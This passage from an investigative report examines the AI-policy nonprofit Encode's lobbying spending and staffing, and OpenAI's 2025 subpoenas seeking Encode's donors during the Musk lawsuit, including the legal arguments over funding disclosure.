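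This is very little by Washington standards. Lobbyists there received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). TheGroup DC's $90,000, some of it from 2026, is less than 0.1% of that.

### Staff and other expenses

Encode's largest expense is probably its staff. Its website lists ten people, seven in Washington and one each in San Francisco, Sacramento and Boston. Nine have leadership, legal or policy jobs, and one works in operations. The one in Sacramento is Seve Christian, the director of California policy. Christian's pay could be a large part of what Encode now spends on lobbying in the state.

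Encode doesn't publish salaries, so any estimate of its payroll is rough. If each person cost $100,000 a year, including benefits and payroll taxes, ten people would cost $1 million a year and two full-time lobbyists would cost $50,000 a quarter. The second figure matches what Encode reported for Gandhi and Billen's work, so the reported amount could be almost entirely their pay, with little left for travel, events or advertising.

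The payroll was probably much smaller in 2025, since Fortune still described Encode as a three-person nonprofit that October. Three people at $100,000 each would cost $300,000. The 2025 tax return may therefore make Encode look much smaller than it is now, and the cost of the larger team should first appear in the 2026 return.

Without a tax return, Encode's actual salaries and programme expenses are unknown. The programme total on a full Form 990 would still be a poor measure of lobbying spending, because it would also include research, public education and other work.

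The form does have a separate line for fees to outside lobbyists, which could help confirm what Encode paid TheGroup DC. Filers must also name their five highest-paid contractors that received more than $100,000. TheGroup DC earned too little in 2025 to be listed, if the $90,000 is right. If it kept charging about $30,000 a quarter, it would pass $100,000 in 2026.

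## The dispute with OpenAI over who funds Encode

In August 2025, OpenAI used a subpoena to ask for a list of everyone who had given Encode money, with the amount and date of each gift. No public record contains such a list. Encode objected, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have received it. No court ruling on the objection has been found.

### Encode's brief in Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk helped launch OpenAI in 2015 and founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023. In 2024 he sued OpenAI over its plan to restructure as a for-profit company that its nonprofit board would no longer control. That November he asked the court for an injunction to stop the plan before trial. A month later, Encode supported his request with an amicus brief, an argument that someone outside a lawsuit submits to help the court decide.

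Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) supports only the part of Musk's request that concerns the restructuring. Encode argued that the nonprofit had a legal duty to pursue safe AI, while the new company would have to balance any public benefit against its stockholders' financial interests. Encode's press release quoted two prominent AI researchers who agreed, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Opposition to the restructuring was common among people worried about AI safety, so the brief is weak evidence of a link to Musk.

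Encode also told the court that nobody except itself or its lawyers had contributed money intended to pay for the brief. That statement would still be true if a donor had paid Encode's salaries and rent without earmarking anything for the brief.

The court accepted the brief, according to the Effective Altruism Forum post *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers nevertheless denied the injunction in March 2025. She called it a "toss-up" whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, Law360 reported in *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

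By then OpenAI had some reason to worry about its competitors. Meta had urged California's attorney general to oppose the restructuring (SiliconANGLE, 2025). In February 2025 Musk led a $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI, and according to court filings he approached Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about helping to finance it (Rogelberg, 2025). OpenAI countersued Musk for harassment. The judge ruled in August that he must face those claims (Malay Mail, 2025).

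### What the subpoenas asked for

*OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that OpenAI served two subpoenas in early August 2025, one addressed to Encode and one to its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. A sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's to his home at dinnertime. Early press coverage described a fairly narrow set of questions about Musk and Zuckerberg. The full list became public in October, when OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, posted it online.

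*OpenAI #15*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, includes a transcription of all nine requests. Mowshowitz is a harsh critic of OpenAI's conduct in this dispute and was one of the three evaluators behind most of Encode's 2025 grant from Jaan Tallinn, so his commentary warrants caution, but Kwon himself published the text of the requests. Several requests refer to "You or ENCODE", which suggests that Kwon posted the subpoena addressed to Calvin.

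Two of the nine requests are about Encode's funding:

- **Request 4** sought all documents about gifts, grants, loans or investments from Musk or his organisations, whether direct or indirect. It included payments that someone had only considered making.
- **Request 5** sought documents "sufficient to show all of ENCODE's funding sources". OpenAI wanted the identity of every contributor and the amount and date of each contribution.

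Encode could have answered Request 5 with a single spreadsheet, because "sufficient to show" doesn't mean every document on the subject. But the request had no minimum amount or start date, and it wasn't limited to Musk, OpenAI's competitors or the costs of the brief. It would have covered even a student's $20 donation in 2021, which is much more detail than Encode has to give the IRS.

OpenAI also asked about contacts with Musk, Meta, Zuckerberg and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which funds Encode. Other requests covered Musk's bid, an open letter to OpenAI and any documents Encode had about OpenAI's governance. In Request 7, OpenAI asked for all documents and communications about SB 53, which the California legislature was still debating. OpenAI listed Musk's possible involvement in the bill only as one example of what to include.

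### Encode's objection and the court's rulings

Calvin waited until Governor Newsom had signed SB 53 before telling the full story on X in October 2025. He wrote that Encode had submitted an objection to handing over its private communications and that OpenAI never replied. Kwon described polite exchanges between the two sides' lawyers, in which Calvin's lawyer said some of the material didn't exist and refused other requests. Both accounts could be true if the exchanges came before the objection or dealt with other matters.

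Kwon added that discovery, the stage at which each side collects evidence, had closed and that most of OpenAI's questions were still unanswered. OpenAI could have asked a judge to order Encode to comply, but there is no sign that it did.

A magistrate judge did limit OpenAI's evidence-gathering more generally. Koenig (2025) reported on 29 August 2025, in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*, that the judge had at least temporarily blocked further discovery on Musk's bid and any part Meta played in it. According to Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, the court had become wary after "having seen the scope of the discovery" OpenAI was attempting. This supports Calvin's complaint that OpenAI was asking for too much, but it didn't settle whether Encode had to name its donors.

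Encode would have had a serious argument against naming its funders. In *Perry v. Schwarzenegger*, the federal appeals court that covers California ruled in 2010 that the First Amendment can protect a political campaign's internal communications from discovery. Courts have long recognised that forcing groups to identify their supporters can also threaten First Amendment rights. The protection isn't absolute, though, and a judge might have allowed a narrower question about Musk or the funding of the brief.

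The dispute probably cost Encode little in legal fees because its lawyers worked for free. Calvin told Field that this saved Encode thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Their work will not appear as income on Encode's Form 990, because the IRS tells organisations to leave donated services out of reported contributions.

Nothing about Encode's funding is known to have come out in 2026. In January, Judge Gonzalez Rogers sent Musk's case to a jury trial set for late April, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026). A judge in a separate copyright case later ordered OpenAI to hand over deposition transcripts from the Musk trial, according to MLex's *US judge in copyright case orders OpenAI to produce depositions*. Nothing indicates that those transcripts discuss Encode's donors.

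### OpenAI's reasons and Encode's reply

Kwon mainly argued that Encode had chosen to involve itself in the lawsuit. He said Encode was one of the first outside groups to file in support of Musk and that its funding "has not been fully disclosed". OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a competing commercial interest. Kwon described the subpoena as a routine way to find out, and said OpenAI had also been asking who funded Encode's work on SB 53.

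Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, accused the company's nonprofit critics of continuing to "duck, dodge, bob, and weave on who is really funding them", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. She wanted to know whether their backers held equity in OpenAI's competitors. On a call with nonprofits that opposed the restructuring, an OpenAI representative suggested that competitors were funding the groups, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gets Conspiracy-Brained, Subpoenas Nonprofits*.

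Calvin wrote that Musk "doesn't fund us, and we've never spoken to him", and that Musk had nothing to do with SB 53. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, called the suggestion of an ulterior motive "false and a distraction". Calvin accepted that OpenAI could have asked in good faith about Encode's funders and Musk, but he objected to the demand for private messages about SB 53, including those with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees.

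Kwon replied that "all documents" is standard legal wording, which lawyers expect to narrow through negotiation. Discovery often works that way, but his reply doesn't explain why OpenAI needed Encode's documents about SB 53 that had nothing to do with Musk. A three-person nonprofit also can't count on having a lawyer to negotiate for it.

Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI, pointed out that filing an amicus brief hadn't made Encode a party to the case. He thought OpenAI's claims against Musk entitled it to ask outsiders about harassment, but only through narrow, well-founded requests. Page had worked with several of the groups that OpenAI subpoenaed, so he wasn't a neutral observer. He noted that at least three of those groups hadn't filed a brief in the case. Kwon explained that they had campaigned against the restructuring and might have had backing from Musk.

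OpenAI had weak grounds for suspicion in at least one other case. It suspected a link between Musk and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity because the coalition's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The owners told the San Francisco Standard that they had named the company after the street, which used to be called Tesla Street.

Some OpenAI staff were uneasy. Joshua Achiam, the company's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

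### Does a competitor fund Encode?

Kwon was right that Encode hadn't fully disclosed its funding, though Encode has no general legal duty to do so. OpenAI has produced no public evidence that Musk, Meta or any other competitor paid Encode.

O'Leary's question about equity applies to Tallinn, Encode's largest known funder. In 2021, he led a $124 million investment round in Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes its recommendations for his donations, so OpenAI could have found this connection without a subpoena.

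Tallinn's support for Encode is weak evidence that a competitor was behind its brief. He was funding work on AI risk years before Anthropic existed, and outside evaluators help decide where his grants go. Most of his recommended support for Encode came in the 2025 round, after the brief. SB 53 also applies to Anthropic. Still, it is reasonable to argue in this case that an advocacy group should disclose its backers' investments.

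### Musk's donations to the Future of Life Institute

The best-documented financial link between Musk and Encode is through FLI. In January 2015, Musk announced a $10 million donation to FLI for research on keeping AI beneficial. His support may have continued, since the European Union's lobbying register still listed the Musk Foundation as FLI's main funder in March 2023. The foundation's tax returns would show the dates and amounts of any grants it made to FLI.

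In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave FLI cryptocurrency valued at about $665 million, more than 60 times Musk's 2015 donation. FLI could easily have paid for its 2024 grant to Encode, a recommended $250,000, without any money from Musk.

The 2015 donation is therefore almost no evidence of who was behind that grant. It was made nine years earlier, before Encode existed, and was for research. A recent gift from Musk that FLI had to pass on to Encode would be much stronger evidence, but no such gift has been found.

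OpenAI had a reason to ask about FLI, which had funded Encode and worked with it on a campaign. But FLI had posted the grant on its website six months before the subpoenas. Calvin's denials concern Musk and don't rule out conversations between Encode and FLI about OpenAI.

### Encode's funding policy and the public record

None of Encode's known funding clearly breaks its rule against taking money from corporations, foreign governments or executives at top AI companies. Tallinn is an investor in Anthropic, not an executive there, and the remaining funders are foundations, other nonprofits or a pooled fund. The policy would rule out a personal gift from Musk or Zuckerberg if Encode counts xAI and Meta as top AI companies. It doesn't specify whether Encode could accept money from a foundation that one of them controls.

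It's also unclear when Encode adopted the policy. The current website can't show whether the same rule applied in its early years, when March On and March On Foundation handled its money.

Encode AI Corporation's first full Form 990 will help show whether the group has kept to its policy, but it won't settle the question. Readers could match the contribution amounts on it to known grants. A $516,000 contribution, for instance, would very likely be Tallinn's. An unexplained $300,000 contribution would show that Encode had a large donor it hadn't named, but it wouldn't identify the donor.

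| Possible source | What Encode's Form 990 could show | What the giver's records could show |
|---|---|---|
| Private foundation, such as the Musk Foundation | Amount, if large | Recipient and amount, on Form 990-PF |
| Individual, including Musk or an AI executive | Amount, if large | Nothing public |
| Donor-advised fund | Amount, if large | Recipient and amount, but not the donor |
| Company | Amount, if large | Usually nothing, unless it gave through a foundation |

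A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity. The donor gives money to the charity, takes the tax deduction and later recommends who should receive it. The charity reports the resulting grant as its own. These accounts mostly give to other charities because grants to a 501(c)(4) require extra checks. A donor-advised gift meant for Encode would therefore more likely have gone through March On Foundation or another charity.

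Foundations' returns can support Calvin's denial but can't prove it. If the Musk Foundation's returns list no payment to Encode, its former sponsors or a charity acting for it, that would rule out a direct grant from the foundation in the years they cover. Musk could still have given as an individual or through a donor-advised fund.

The timing of the brief is also a problem because much of the money for Encode's work in 2024 probably went through its fiscal sponsors. Even a complete 2025 return naming every donor would leave out most of the period OpenAI was asking about. The sponsors' records of gifts earmarked for Encode would cover that period, but they aren't public.
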